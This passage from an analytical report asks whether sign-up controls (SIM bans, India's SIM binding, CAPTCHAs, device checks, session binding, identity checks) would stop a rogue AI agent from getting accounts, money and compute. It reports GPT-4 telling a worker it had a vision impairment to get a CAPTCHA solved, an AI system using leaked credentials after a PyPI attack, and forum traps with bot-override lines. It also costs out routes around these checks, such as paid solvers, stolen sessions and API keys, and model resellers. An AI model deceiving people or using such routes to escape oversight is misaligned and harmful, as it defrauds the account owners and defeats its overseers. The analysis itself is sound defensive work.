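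The British ban covers devices that can use five or more SIM cards at once or interchangeably (Jackson, 2026, *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks*). The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April, and the ban took effect six months later. People with a good reason to own such a device are exempt, and the Home Office's *Possession and supply of SIM farms* (2026) gives guidance on legitimate uses. The maximum penalty in England and Wales is an unlimited fine.

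Under the ban, police no longer have to connect a farm to a particular fraud before acting. They still have to find the farms, and Jackson notes that recent British investigations uncovered some in ordinary homes. The operator VodafoneThree has worked with law enforcement on a way to recognise suspected farms from its own network. Information it provided contributed to eight arrests and the recovery of more than a million stolen card details. That case concerned scam texts, so it doesn't show how the ban has affected the supply of verification codes.

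Britain's law does not apply to SIM farms abroad. Infrawatch's founder said in April that no other country had outlawed them, but Russia has since moved in the same direction. BFM.ru's *Физлицам закроют доступ к сим-боксам* (2026) reported in August that private individuals there would lose access to SIM boxes.

Russia's ban on third-party registration has had the clearest effect so far. Vendors had stopped offering verifications with Russian numbers by September 2025, so the Russian price of $0.08 predates the ban. But vendors operating from Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. The ban makes almost no difference to a rogue agent that can use a number from any country, as long as the next cheapest country costs only a few cents more. It would matter more to someone who needs to look Russian on Telegram.

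### India's SIM-binding order

Under the measures above, an applicant still has to control a number for only a minute. India's telecom department wants messaging apps to test for longer. Under its directions of 28 November 2025, an app that registers a user with an Indian number must keep checking that the SIM card or eSIM (a SIM built into the phone) is active and present in the user's device. The department extended the deadline to 31 December 2026 after requests from the industry, according to Outlook Business' *Dot Extends SIM-Binding Deadline For Messaging Apps To Dec 31*. On 4 December 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *SIM Binding From January 1* still gave 1 January 2027 as the starting date.

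The department complains that accounts keep working after someone removes the SIM card, deactivates it or takes it abroad. Hindustan Times' *SIM-binding takes effect on Jan 1, 2027* quotes the department as arguing that this lets fraudsters use Indian numbers to run anonymous scams from other countries.

SIM binding resembles the partial solution Douceur noted of testing for a resource that the applicant must keep holding. Today a vendor can sell a code, reuse the card for another platform and then throw it away. Under the order, the card would have to stay active and in a device for as long as the customer used the messaging account. If the operators of the Latvian service did go through nearly eight sets of cards, SIM binding would have disabled every Indian messaging account that depended on a discarded card. Vendors would have to charge something closer to rent, so the price would rise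 with the lifetime of the account.

An agent running on a rented server has no SIM slot, so it would also need somebody to host the phone. Such hosting may not be hard to buy. TechRadar describes phone-farm software that already lets customers control devices remotely, and a check for an active SIM would not distinguish a phone in a farm from one in someone's pocket.

The department has also softened the rule for web versions of the apps, which software can use more easily than a phone. The original directions would have required services to log web users out every six hours and make them link their phone again. The revised version relies on a risk assessment instead, with immediate termination if the service suspects fraud. An agent that avoided raising suspicion might therefore keep a web session open for a long time.

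According to NDTV Profit's *No Active SIM, No Messaging*, the order would cause trouble for honest users who keep their SIM in a second phone or rely mainly on Wi-Fi. Hindustan Times also lists those who travel abroad or change phones often. It is unclear which apps the order will cover, and NDTV Profit describes Signal's position as unresolved.

The order covers only messaging accounts with Indian numbers, not email, hosting, freelance or payment accounts. A rogue agent could still register a messaging account with a number from another country.

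## CAPTCHAs and automated bot detection

Many sign-up forms check that the user is human before asking for a phone number. The best-known test is reCAPTCHA, which launched in 2007 and now belongs to Google. Google has redesigned it several times, partly because software kept getting better at solving the puzzles.

### From distorted text to a risk score

The first CAPTCHAs showed distorted text, on the assumption that software could not read it. But Shet (2014) reported in *Are you a robot?* that AI could solve even the hardest variant with 99.8% accuracy. By then, Google had built a system that analyzed a visitor's behavior before, during and after the test. Visitors who seemed human only had to tick a box, while the others got a puzzle, such as picking out photos of cats.

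In 2018 Google released a third version of reCAPTCHA, which has no puzzle. It runs in the background and gives the site a score for how suspicious a visit looks (Liu, 2018, *Introducing reCAPTCHA v3*). The site decides what to do with the score. It might let most visitors through and ask the rest for a code sent to their phone.

Hidden detectors of this kind may depend less on behavior than their makers suggest. Agrawal argues in *Guilty until proven human* that they measure browser fingerprints (the combination of settings that makes a browser recognizable), the reputation of internet addresses, cookie history and traffic patterns. If so, a person with an unusual browser could score worse than an agent with an ordinary one. Agrawal works at Roundtable, which builds a competing human check. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compares five hidden detectors,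 including reCAPTCHA v3 and Roundtable's own, and reports significant differences in how well they catch agents.

In April 2026 Google made reCAPTCHA part of a larger product called Fraud Defense. Sites can use it to admit some AI agents, block others, and ask suspicious visitors to scan a QR code with a phone. Zhen (2026), in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*, writes that Google's fraud data already protects over 14 million domains, so a change to its checks could affect a large part of the web at once. According to Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes*, sites can also set their own rules for when a challenge appears, based on the risk score, the visitor's address or network, or the verified identity of a bot.

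| Version | What the visitor does | What software supposedly can't do |
|---|---|---|
| First (2007) | Types distorted text | Read the text |
| Second (2014) | Ticks a box and sometimes picks out photos | Act like a person on the page, or recognise objects |
| Third (2018) | Nothing | Use the site without leaving a suspicious pattern |
| QR code (2026, in preview) | Scans a code with a phone | Get the use of an approved phone |

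### Paid human solvers

Spammers could pay people to solve CAPTCHAs instead of waiting for better software. This market was already mature when Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) argued in *Re: CAPTCHAs* that CAPTCHAs could increasingly be judged in purely economic terms. In November 2010, Krebs on Security described a service that charged about $1 per 1,000 solved puzzles. It claimed a success rate of at least 80%, billed only for correct answers, and relied on low-paid workers in China, India and Eastern Europe.

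Prices had barely changed by January 2012. Boing Boing's *Virtual sweatshops versus CAPTCHAs* (2012) reported that one operation charged customers 70 cents to $1 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs and paid its workers 35 cents to $1. At an assumed ten seconds per CAPTCHA, a worker would have made between 13 and 36 cents an hour.

In a 2023 test, GPT-4 got a human to solve a CAPTCHA for it. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, ran the test before OpenAI released the model, to examine whether it could gather resources and avoid being shut down. GPT-4 messaged a worker on an odd-jobs site for help. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Because researchers carried out the steps on the web for the model, the test showed that GPT-4 could persuade a person to help, but not that it could find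 and pay one alone.

### How well AI models solve CAPTCHAs

More recent models can often solve the puzzles themselves. In *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, Roundtable tested three models from 2025 on reCAPTCHA v2's image puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 60% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56% and GPT-5 in 28%. GPT-5 did worst largely because it reasoned for so long that the puzzles timed out.

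The agents made about five attempts per trial, and their success rates on single puzzles were lower than their success rates per trial. Gemini solved 56% of the puzzles in which the pictures stayed fixed in a three-by-three grid. No model solved more than 2% of the puzzles in which one object could spread across several squares. A site that allowed only one attempt would therefore have stopped many more of the runs. The trials took place on Google's demonstration page, which lacks some of the browser restrictions agents would meet on a real site.

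Other researchers assembled their own puzzles, and their results depend heavily on which puzzles they chose. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 20 modern types. *MCA-Bench* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tests a small, freely downloadable model after training it on 20 CAPTCHA tasks. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces 27 new types designed to defeat agents, and *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents ten types under increasingly realistic conditions.

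| Test | Puzzles | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Open CaptchaWorld* | 225 puzzles of 20 types | 93.3% | About 40% (o3) |
| *MCA-Bench* | Three-by-three image grids only | 88% | 96% (the small trained model) |
| Roundtable | reCAPTCHA v2, 75 trials | Not measured | 60% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Liu and colleagues | 519 puzzles of 27 new types | 98.8% | 5.9% (GPT-5.2) |
| Song and colleagues | Ten types on a clean page | Not given | 90% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
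| Song and colleagues | Eight of those types, with a check on how the agent solved them | Not given | 45% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

Models improved quickly on the older puzzles. Less than a year after *Open CaptchaWorld* appeared, Liu and colleagues found that leading models solved 80% to 100% of the puzzles in some existing types. The *MCA-Bench* result also matters for rogue agents, because a small model can run on cheap hardware and no AI company can withdraw it. But the model in *MCA-Bench* still scored well below people on some tasks, such as grids cut from a single image (35% against 74%).

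Sites may gain more from checking how a visitor solves a puzzle than from making the puzzle harder. In some of Song and colleagues' tests, a correct answer counted only if the recorded clicks and drags were consistent with solving the puzzle properly. This rule cut Claude Opus 4.6's score from 88% to 23.8% on the same eight puzzle types. Harder versions of five types lowered its score only to 62%, and adding clutter to the page lowered it only to 79.2%. The results include no human scores, so it is unclear how many honest visitors the same rule would turn away.

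The very low scores in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* partly result from how the researchers selected the puzzles. They kept a puzzle type only if Gemini 3 Flash solved less than 30% of a pilot set and people solved more than 90% of a sample. The results show that puzzles people solve far more often than models still existed in early 2026, but not how long that gap will last. None of these tests includes Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so the scores may understate what the strongest agents can now do.

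Liu and colleagues also argue that attacks on their puzzles would be financially ruinous, but their figures only partly support this. Testing GPT-5.2 cost $3,122. Its score on every puzzle type is a multiple of 20%, which suggests that it tried five puzzles of each type and solved eight of 135, at about $390 per solved puzzle. But testing Gemini 3 Flash on the full set cost only $6.50, and it scored 3.2%, which works out to about 1.25 cents per attempt and 39 cents per solved puzzle.

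The cheap model needs about 31 attempts for each success, so its cost per solved puzzle depends heavily on how the site responds to failures. The earlier formula for SMS codes added a cost *f* for each failed attempt. If each failure gets the agent's address banned and a new address costs $1 (the invented figure used there), the cost per solved puzzle rises from 39 cents to about $31.

A human solver would avoid most of those failures. People took 31 seconds on average, so a worker paid $2 an hour (another invented figure) would cost less than two cents per puzzle. Making a puzzle harder for software raises this cost only if the puzzle also takes people longer, and people are more likely to abandon slow CAPTCHAs.

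### What sites check besides the puzzle

The reputation of an internet address depends on past traffic from it and the kind of network it belongs to. Rented servers start with a worse reputation because their addresses belong to hosting companies, whose networks few people use to browse the web. A site can challenge or refuse an entire hosting network with one rule, and Tenner blamed such a refusal for keeping it off GitHub. To get around this, an agent on a rented server would have to pay for a second connection through a network that people normally browse from. Sites can also challenge or refuse honest people who share an address with strangers, as VPN customers and many mobile users do.

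Device attestation uses hardware or system software on a phone or computer to verify that the device is genuine and runs approved software. Google's QR challenge similarly requires an approved device, either an Android phone with a recent version of Google Play Services or an Apple device running version 15 or later of its operating system. A rented server is neither, so an agent running on one would need access to somebody's phone, perhaps one in a phone farm.

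Zhen writes that the QR challenge should make automated fraud "economically unviable". That depends on how many scans Google accepts from one phone. If a $100 phone could pass 20 checks a day for a year (these figures are also invented), each check would cost about 1.4 cents. Some agents may not need a phone, because Google still offers picture and audio puzzles to users who can't complete the phone check. As with the email providers, the agent's cost depends on the easiest option available.

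Removing those alternatives would shut out people without a suitable phone. heise online's *Google's new reCAPTCHA* warns of problems for people who use versions of Android without Google's services. CyberInsider names GrapheneOS, CalyxOS and /e/OS, which people often choose for privacy. Passing the check also doesn't show who is holding the phone, or on whose behalf.

Anonymous tokens let a visitor prove to many sites that they have passed a check without being tracked across those sites. In the Privacy Pass standard, an issuer checks the visitor, often through device attestation. It then signs a batch of tokens without seeing their final form, so it can't recognise them later. The visitor gives each site one token, and the site can verify the signature without learning anything about who the visitor is.

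The effort or money a rogue agent needs for each token is the amount required to pass the issuer's check, divided by the number of tokens the issuer then grants. A strict issuer with a low limit could make tokens hard to get, while a lenient one would let a single phone supply many agents. Someone whose browser or device no issuer supports gets no tokens and has to go through the site's other checks.

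Proof of work makes the visitor's computer perform a calculation before the site responds. The calculation has to be light enough for an old phone, which is the first limit that Douceur proved. On a server with a hypothetical price of two cents an hour, ten seconds of calculation would cost about $0.00006, far less than the $0.001 that human solvers charged in 2010. This could still discourage someone who loads millions of pages, but it would hardly affect an agent that wants one account. People with old phones would wait the longest.

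A reader of Schneier's post made a related proposal that AI agents that identify themselves could pay $0.00001 or do a calculation instead of solving a CAPTCHA. That would answer Tenner's complaint that agents gain nothing by being honest. But a rogue agent could do either as easily as an agent with an owner. To tell the two apart, a site would need evidence of who is responsible for an agent, such as a signature that ties its traffic to a known operator.

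### Traps for language models

Some small online communities have set traps in their sign-up forms by including instructions meant for a language model. The second email that Schneier published in September describes a survey of these traps on Lemmy, a social network of independently run servers. The sender, also a self-described AI agent, contacted 497 servers and got answers from 477. Of these, 257 required newcomers to fill in an application, and eight of the 257 forms (3.1%) contained such an instruction.

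The form on the largest of the eight servers, which has 58,455 users, includes a line telling any bot to ignore the rest of the form and answer a sum. People skip this line, so a model that obeys it can be identified. Another form puts its instruction in invisible characters that normally only software would read. The eight servers have 67,110 of the network's 530,509 users.

The survey's origin is unverified, like that of Tenner's letter, and Schneier did not report checking the numbers. The author says the survey tool is public, so others could repeat the count.

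These traps work only on a model that treats any text on a page as an order. A more careful model would recognise the line as a test and fill in the form as a person would, and the email's author concedes that the technique catches only naive models. A script can check the requested answer on only three of the eight forms, so a moderator presumably has to notice odd answers on the others. If the author really is an agent, it is a counterexample, since it found all eight traps and understood their purpose.

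### The delay and the price

A CAPTCHA adds little to the cost of a sign-up. At the 2010 rate, solving CAPTCHAs for a million sign-ups would cost about $1,000, while a million SMS codes would cost about $80,000 at the average price for Facebook verification. The $1,000 would matter to a spammer whose accounts earn a fraction of a cent each, but a rogue agent that needs one email account and one hosting account would pay almost nothing.

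Even a tiny fee can stop an agent that has no money yet. Mythos 5 could not pay for a phone number, so it could not have paid a CAPTCHA solver either.

Delay also costs an agent money, because it has to pay for computing while it works on a puzzle. Liu and colleagues report that models set to reason at length could take 16 to 77 minutes on a single complex puzzle. During that time the site can detect the unusual visit and require another check, such as a phone code. *Economics of CAPTCHA* (2010), a blog post about Motoyama and colleagues' paper, presents this kind of friction as the main benefit, because it lets a site use its heavier checks less often and spares honest users.

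A correct CAPTCHA answer does not show that a human will use the account, because software can get the answer from a paid human solver.

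## Stolen login sessions and resold accounts

The controls described so far apply mostly when someone opens an account. A thief who takes over an existing account can skip them, because the owner has already typed in the phone code, solved the CAPTCHA and perhaps shown a passport.

Often the thief doesn't need the owner's password, because a stolen session cookie is enough. A website gives the browser this cookie after a successful login so that the customer doesn't have to log in again at every click. The cookie is a small file containing a long random value, which the browser sends back with every request. The site looks up the value and opens the account it belongs to. A copy of the cookie also works in another browser, unless the site checks something else.

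A site issues a session cookie only after login, so whoever holds the cookie skips the password, any code sent to the owner's phone and the identity check done when the account was opened. Europol's *Steal, Deal and Repeat* (2025) notes that these cookies often stay valid for a long time, even if nobody is actively using the service.

A single theft can also give access to several accounts. Many people use single sign-on, which lets them log in to other sites through one main account. Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* lists single sign-on tokens among the data that one common type of malware can expose. A stolen email account is similarly useful because many services send password resets there.

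### Lumma and the trade in infostealer logs

Infostealers are malware that copies passwords and login sessions from infected devices. The data taken from one device is called an infostealer log. *Tracking What Works* (2026) analyzed 53,896 logs, which also contained browsing histories, lists of files and details of the victims' machines. According to Bitdefender's *LummaStealer Is Getting a Second Life Alongside CastleLoader*, the infostealer Lumma can also take personal documents, identity numbers, cryptocurrency wallets and backup codes for two-factor login. A log may therefore already contain the answers to questions that a site asks later.

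Lumma's developers have rented the malware out to other criminals since 2022. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* reports over 394,000 infected Windows computers between 16 March and 16 May 2025. An FBI advisory cites private-sector figures of more than 21,000 market listings for Lumma logs between April and June 2024, up 71.7% on a year earlier. Some victims got the malware through fake CAPTCHA pages, which told them to run a command on their computer to prove they were human.

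The rental price roughly indicates what a log costs to produce. Lumma's plans cost $250 to $1,000, its source code cost $20,000, and its main developer claimed about 400 active clients in November 2023. If the plans were monthly and 400 clients shared the 394,000 computers equally, each client infected about 490 a month and paid between 50 cents and $2 in rent per computer. The client count comes from the developer and is more than a year older than the infection count, and the estimate leaves out what clients paid to spread the malware. Still, a log can contain logins for many sites, so the cost per stolen account could be very low.

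In May 2025 American authorities and Microsoft tried to shut Lumma down. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Seizes Domains Behind Major Information-Stealing Malware Operation* reports that on 19 May the government seized two domains where Lumma's customers logged in, that the administrators announced three replacements the next day, and that the government seized those a day later. Microsoft had about 2,300 more domains seized or blocked. In Risky Bulletin's *Authorities and security firms take down DanaBot and Lumma Stealer*, the researcher Ann Pham thought the operation was "most likely done and dusted", because its customers would have moved to competitors before it came back.

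Lumma recovered within weeks. Trend Micro's *Back to Business* reports that the number of accounts Lumma targeted among the company's customers fell only slightly in May and returned to its usual level during June and July. Lumma's developer said the police never physically seized the main server because it was in a country they could not reach.

Lumma lost more business in autumn 2025, when someone published the identities of its alleged core members. According to Trend Micro, Lumma's activity then fell markedly and many customers moved to rivals such as Vidar and StealC. This is roughly what Pham had expected the police action to achieve. But activity rose again from the week of 20 October, and Bitdefender described Lumma as "back at scale" less than a year after the takedown.

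StealC, which had gained some of those customers, became the next target. In June 2026 police and companies acted against 326 servers and 142 domains in an operation against StealC and Amadey, a program often used to deliver StealC, according to Help Net Security's *Law enforcement hits StealC and Amadey malware networks* (2026). Microsoft had linked the two to more than 140,000 infected computers in two weeks of May. Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026) reports that police still found 102 StealC servers to take down in November.

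These raids seem to have had little effect on the supply of stolen accounts beyond a few weeks. They may do more to limit how long criminals can use the accounts they have already stolen. Police recovered 27 million login credentials in the June operation, according to The Brussels Times' *€41m crypto frozen in operation targeting ‘cybercrime-as-a-service’ networks*, and over 6 million in November. Public notification services will warn some of the November victims. If those victims change their passwords and end their open sessions, the corresponding logs lose much of their value.

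### Accounts made for sale

Sellers also register new accounts in bulk. Microsoft has sued one such group, which it calls Storm-1152. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (August 2026) surveyed shops that openly advertised accounts.

| Account | Advertised price |
|---|---|
| Gmail | From about $1.37 |
| TikTok | About $3.20 |
| X, new | $9 |
| X, old | $20 |
| Amazon's cloud service, AWS | $30, $45 or $70 |
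| Google Ads, agency account | £5 to €300 |

A new X account costs about 90 times as much as the ten-cent SMS code needed to open one. The difference has to cover an email address, a connection X accepts, the seller's time, any accounts X suspends before the sale, and the seller's profit. The price of a code is therefore a poor guide to the price of a finished account, at least for a buyer who can't do the rest of the work.

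Buyers pay an extra $11 for an old X account because old accounts escape the filters that sites apply to new ones. DomainTools warns that some sellers leave accounts dormant for months for this reason. Other old accounts are probably stolen. DomainTools considers this near-certain for Reddit accounts with high "karma", a score that takes years of real participation to earn.

An AWS account would be the most useful item in the table for an agent that needs somewhere to run, but Tenner could not have afforded even the $30 version. The buyer would also have to keep paying Amazon once any free credit ran out.

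Some shops advertise accounts that have already passed an identity check. One sells TikTok accounts registered under a real name, as Chinese rules require, and others offer "verified" accounts with Stripe, PayPal and banks. If these accounts are genuine, the people named on them may be victims of identity theft, or they may have sold the accounts knowingly, just as some people rent out their freelance accounts.

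DomainTools blames the supply on companies that want to report fast growth. It argues that their product teams weaken sign-up checks over their fraud teams' objections. The survey doesn't test this explanation, and some companies may instead keep checks weak to avoid losing honest customers.

A buyer can't be sure of getting a working account. The identity company Okta describes a seller who wanted $40 for an account with an AI video service. The seller claimed that an account created for sale was better than a hacked one, because hacked accounts were more likely to be shut down. This is plausible, since a created account has no previous owner to complain. But the seller also falsely claimed that the account would become a paid membership after its trial. The same seller had been banned from a criminal forum after defrauding other customers. Even an honest seller knows the password and may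 control the recovery address, so the buyer depends on the seller not to take the account back.

The same video service logged over 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 internet addresses, or about 420 per address. A fraud team can look for that kind of volume. A rogue agent that wanted a single account would not produce that pattern, but it would benefit from the sellers' scale if it bought from them.

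### Resold access to AI models

Unless a rogue agent has a copy of its model's weights, it has to pay a company to run the model. AI companies have begun to check who their customers are. According to Okta, Anthropic said in April 2026 that it would require a government ID and a live selfie for some new accounts.

Resellers let a buyer avoid this check. The buyer sends requests to the reseller, which forwards them to the AI company through its own accounts and returns the answers. Okta found discounts of 70% to 90% on subscriptions. Many resellers accept cryptocurrency and ask for no personal information. The market exists largely because people want cheap access or live in countries, such as China, where the American companies don't offer their models.

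One reseller charges 5% to 15% of the official price, which it says it can do by pooling accounts that still have free credit for new customers, such as the $100 that Amazon offers. At those rates, $100 of credit brings in $5 to $15, so the reseller has to obtain each account for less than that. The $30 that one shop charges for an AWS account would be too much, unless the account carried more credit. A sign-up control that added $15 to the cost of each account could make this business unprofitable, but it would matter little to an honest company that opens one account.

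The resellers that Okta examined were small. A configuration mistake revealed that one had 872 active users, and another had fewer than 1,000. Okta considers the Chinese-language market much larger.

An agent that relied on a reseller could lose access at any moment, because the AI company might close the pooled accounts. The reseller can also read every request. Some resellers advertise a leading model but supply a cheaper one. A human customer would then get worse answers, but an agent relies on the model for all its planning and might be unable to continue its work. The AI company's safeguards may also still apply to the agent's requests.

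### The key stolen from METR

Programs usually identify themselves to an AI company with an API key, a long string sent with each request so that the company knows which account to bill. Anyone who copies the key can use the company's models at the account holder's expense without logging in.

METR, which is reviewing the Anthropic and AISI incidents, lost such a key in March (METR, 2026). One of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server, and a software fault disabled the login page for several days. An attacker found the server, took the key and used it for three weeks. The stolen usage would have cost about $600,000.

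METR overlooked the theft because its evaluations often use a lot of computing and produce odd errors. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so no bill arrived, and METR could not set a spending limit on the key at the time. It has since added spending alerts where it can. A customer paying by credit card would probably have noticed charges of $29,000 a day much sooner. But a rogue agent would have good reason to use less, and a thief who used a thousandth as much, about $29 a day, might have gone unnoticed at METR for far longer.

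Other organisations also leave credentials publicly exposed. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) searched public websites for working credentials. It identified 557 types of credential but could confirm validity for only 14 services, so its count of working credentials is a minimum. Mythos 5 also used leaked credentials after the PyPI attack.

Okta recommends replacing permanent keys with tokens that soon expire. A program gets each token by presenting an identifier and a secret. A thief who copies only the token soon loses access, but one who copies the secret can keep requesting new tokens. The change helps only if companies protect the secret better than they protected the old key.

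### Sessions bound to a device

Malware on a computer can read the files and memory where the browser keeps its cookies. For this reason Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, argue that software alone cannot reliably prevent the theft on any operating system. Google's answer, Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), lets the thief copy the cookie but makes the copy useless:

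1. At login, the browser asks the computer's security chip to create a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key can't leave the chip, and the site receives the public one.
2. The site issues a session cookie that expires quickly.
3. Before renewing the cookie, the site requires proof that the browser can use the private key.
4. The owner's browser supplies this proof in the background. A thief's browser can't, so the stolen cookie soon stops working.

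DBSC became publicly available in Chrome 146 on Windows in April 2026, with macOS due to follow. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced on 28 May that Google Workspace customers on Windows would have it on by default and could not turn it off. DBSC is also available for personal Google accounts. Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction in session theft" for protected sessions but give no figure.

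Other websites' cookies remain as easy to reuse as before until those sites add support themselves. Google is still working on protection for single sign-on across different sites and for devices without a security chip. Malware that stays on the owner's computer could also use the session from there, where the private key is available. This is harder for the criminals' customers than pasting a cookie into their own browser, but a patient agent might manage it.

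DBSC does not stop buyers from using accounts made for sale, because a buyer who logs in with the seller's password starts a new session, which the site binds to the buyer's own device. Sites also cannot use DBSC to find one party with many accounts, because Google designed it to create a separate key for each session so that sites could not track people.

### Passkeys, repeat checks and alerts

A passkey protects the login because it leaves no password for malware to copy or a fake website to collect. But the site still issues a session cookie afterwards, and malware can wait for the owner to log in and then steal it. Device-bound sessions protect this later stage, so an account with only one of the two protections is still open to theft.

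Okta, which sells sign-up software with passkey support, also recommends that AI companies require a passkey at sign-up. It argues that attackers cannot create passkeys in bulk, and it has not yet seen one in any sign-up fraud that it tracks. That may only be because few companies require passkeys, which leaves fraudsters no reason to find a way to create them. Okta concedes that a passkey won't stop a determined human from creating an account. It might not stop a determined agent that needs only one account either.

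Repeat checks catch some thieves who already have a working session. DomainTools advises companies to look for a login from a new region and a completely different device, followed at once by a change of recovery email. The company should then demand further proof before it allows the change. That proof has to be something that was not on the infected computer, such as a passkey on the owner's phone, because a backup code or a scan of an identity card could come from the same log as the cookie.

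Login alerts notify the account's owner, who knows whether the login was genuine. They work best if they reach a second device, because a thief who controls the owner's email can delete the warning. They also depend on somebody reading them, and METR's staff had grown used to spurious errors. After the theft, METR added new alerts and worked to reduce unnecessary ones.

### How long a stolen account lasts

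METR's figure of three weeks is one of the few published for how long a thief kept a stolen credential, but a single unusual case can't represent the whole market. How long a thief can use an account depends mainly on how often the owner checks it and how quickly the company reacts. An abandoned account might last for years, although DomainTools advises companies to flag accounts that suddenly become active after long disuse.

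A stolen session that soon expires can still be enough for a thief, who may need only minutes to empty a cryptocurrency wallet. An agent that wants a regular income needs the account until it has finished the work and received the payout. On a freelance platform, the owner can see clients' messages, and the wages go to the owner's bank account. To collect the money, the agent would have to change the payout details, which is the kind of change that should trigger a repeat identity check.

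When an agent uses a stolen hosting account, the owner gets the bill. Once the owner complains, the hosting company can shut down the server, and the agent loses everything stored there. When METR traced its stolen key, it stopped the compromised server and replaced all the credentials on it. An agent could spread copies of itself over several stolen accounts, but it would have to keep finding new ones at least as fast as owners recovered the old ones.

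Stolen accounts could be more useful to an agent at the start, when it has no money. Mythos 5 never got a phone number, but a few minutes of access to someone else's wallet would have been enough to buy one.

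## North Korean IT workers and rented freelance accounts

A stolen freelance account pays into its owner's bank account, so an agent that wanted a steady income would need a more lasting arrangement. North Korea has had such an arrangement since at least 2019. Thousands of its programmers work remotely for foreign companies under other people's names, because few employers would knowingly hire North Koreans. They are the closest human precedent for a rogue agent looking for paid work, since they can do the job but can't sign up as themselves.

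The total revenue is large but uncertain. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* puts it at nearly $800 million in 2024, without explaining the estimate. The five court cases in the table below total roughly $26 million over several years. Volz's *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream* reports that CrowdStrike, an American security company that works with the FBI on these schemes, identified about two new cases a day in September 2026. Those are probably a small part of the total.

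### Laptop farms and a shop for identities

Christina Chapman ran one of the largest known operations from her home in Arizona. Companies posted laptops to what they thought was a new employee's address. Chapman kept the laptops running so that workers abroad could control them remotely, an arrangement known as a laptop farm. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) reports that the workers used 68 stolen identities to get jobs at 309 American companies and two international ones. On average, each identity was used at between four and five companies and brought in about $250,000.

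Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, ran a website that sold and rented identities to overseas workers, who used them from 2021 onwards on freelance platforms based in California and Pennsylvania. He managed as many as 871 identities, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. CyberScoop reports that he created more than 2,500 fraudulent accounts with freelance platforms, money transmitters, email services and social networks. He rented the accounts to customers without the consent of the people named on them.

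In the newest case, prosecutors in Ohio unsealed an indictment in October 2026 alleging that several Americans let the scheme use their names and personal details for a share of the proceeds, according to Vicens in *DOJ arrests two, seizes 187 devices in North Korean laptop farm crackdown*. This is credential lending, in which a real person lets someone else use their identity.

The table also includes two New Jersey men, Kejia and Zhenxing Wang, and two men who ran separate laptop farms in Tennessee and New York. Help Net Security's *Two US nationals jailed over scheme that generated $5 million* (2026) describes the New Jersey case, and ITPro's *Two US nationals sentenced for role in prolific fake worker laptop farms* is the source for the other two men. Fortune (2025) gives the amount that Chapman charged the workers.

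| Case | Companies | Identities | Workers' earnings | Known pay of helpers | Prison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 311 | 68 | Over $17 million | $176,850 | 102 months |
| Didenko | 40 | Up to 871 | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Not stated | 60 months |
| Kejia and Zhenxing Wang | Over 100 | At least 80 | Over $5 million | At least $696,000 among six people | 108 and 92 months |
| Knoot and Prince | Nearly 70 | Not stated | Over $1.2 million | $89,000 (Prince only) | 18 months each |
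| Ohio indictment | Over 70 | 25 | At least $3 million | A share of proceeds | No verdict yet |

Police have raided a growing number of laptop farms. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected farms in 16 states and the seizure of 29 financial accounts and 21 websites. The accounts held only tens of thousands of dollars, presumably because the helpers moved wages abroad quickly. In September 2026 the FBI raided more than 40 homes in Texas and seized about 187 devices. Prosecutors announced the Texas raids together with the Ohio indictment, but the Justice Department did not answer when Greig asked whether the two were connected (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*).

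The laptop farms seem to be getting smaller. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) explains that the workers now spread their laptops over more homes so that they don't lose too many in a single raid. The seizures fit this account. Agents took more than 90 laptops from Chapman's house in October 2023, about nine devices per location in October 2024, between six and seven laptops in June 2025 and fewer than five devices in Texas. These searches were part of different investigations and some of the counts include other equipment, so the trend is only rough.

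### What the workers needed people for

CrowdStrike, quoted in Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026), argues that a helper in the United States solves "physical, financial, and legal" problems. Without a helper, the workers could not receive an employer's hardware, appear to be in the country or pass the identity checks for a job.

| Task | How the workers managed it | Would an agent need a person? |
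|---|---|---|
| Holding the laptop | A helper kept it at home | Yes, if the client sends one |
| Passing the video call | The worker appeared, or paid someone else to | Perhaps not |
| Giving fingerprints or a urine sample | A paid helper went | Yes |
| Receiving the pay | A helper's bank account, a shell company's account, or an account with a money transmitter | It would need a person's identity, but perhaps not their help |

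Video calls may be the easiest of these to handle without a person. According to Fortune, CrowdStrike thinks the workers "very likely" use live deepfakes in interviews so that one worker can apply for the same position several times with different faces. But the FBI reports that the workers increasingly pay Americans to appear on camera for them.

The workers also needed help collecting their wages. Chapman received some of the wages by direct deposit into her own bank accounts, and she forged payroll checks made out in the stolen names. The Wangs set up companies with no staff, whose accounts took in millions of dollars from employers. Didenko's customers used money transmitters, so nobody had to open an account in person at an American bank.

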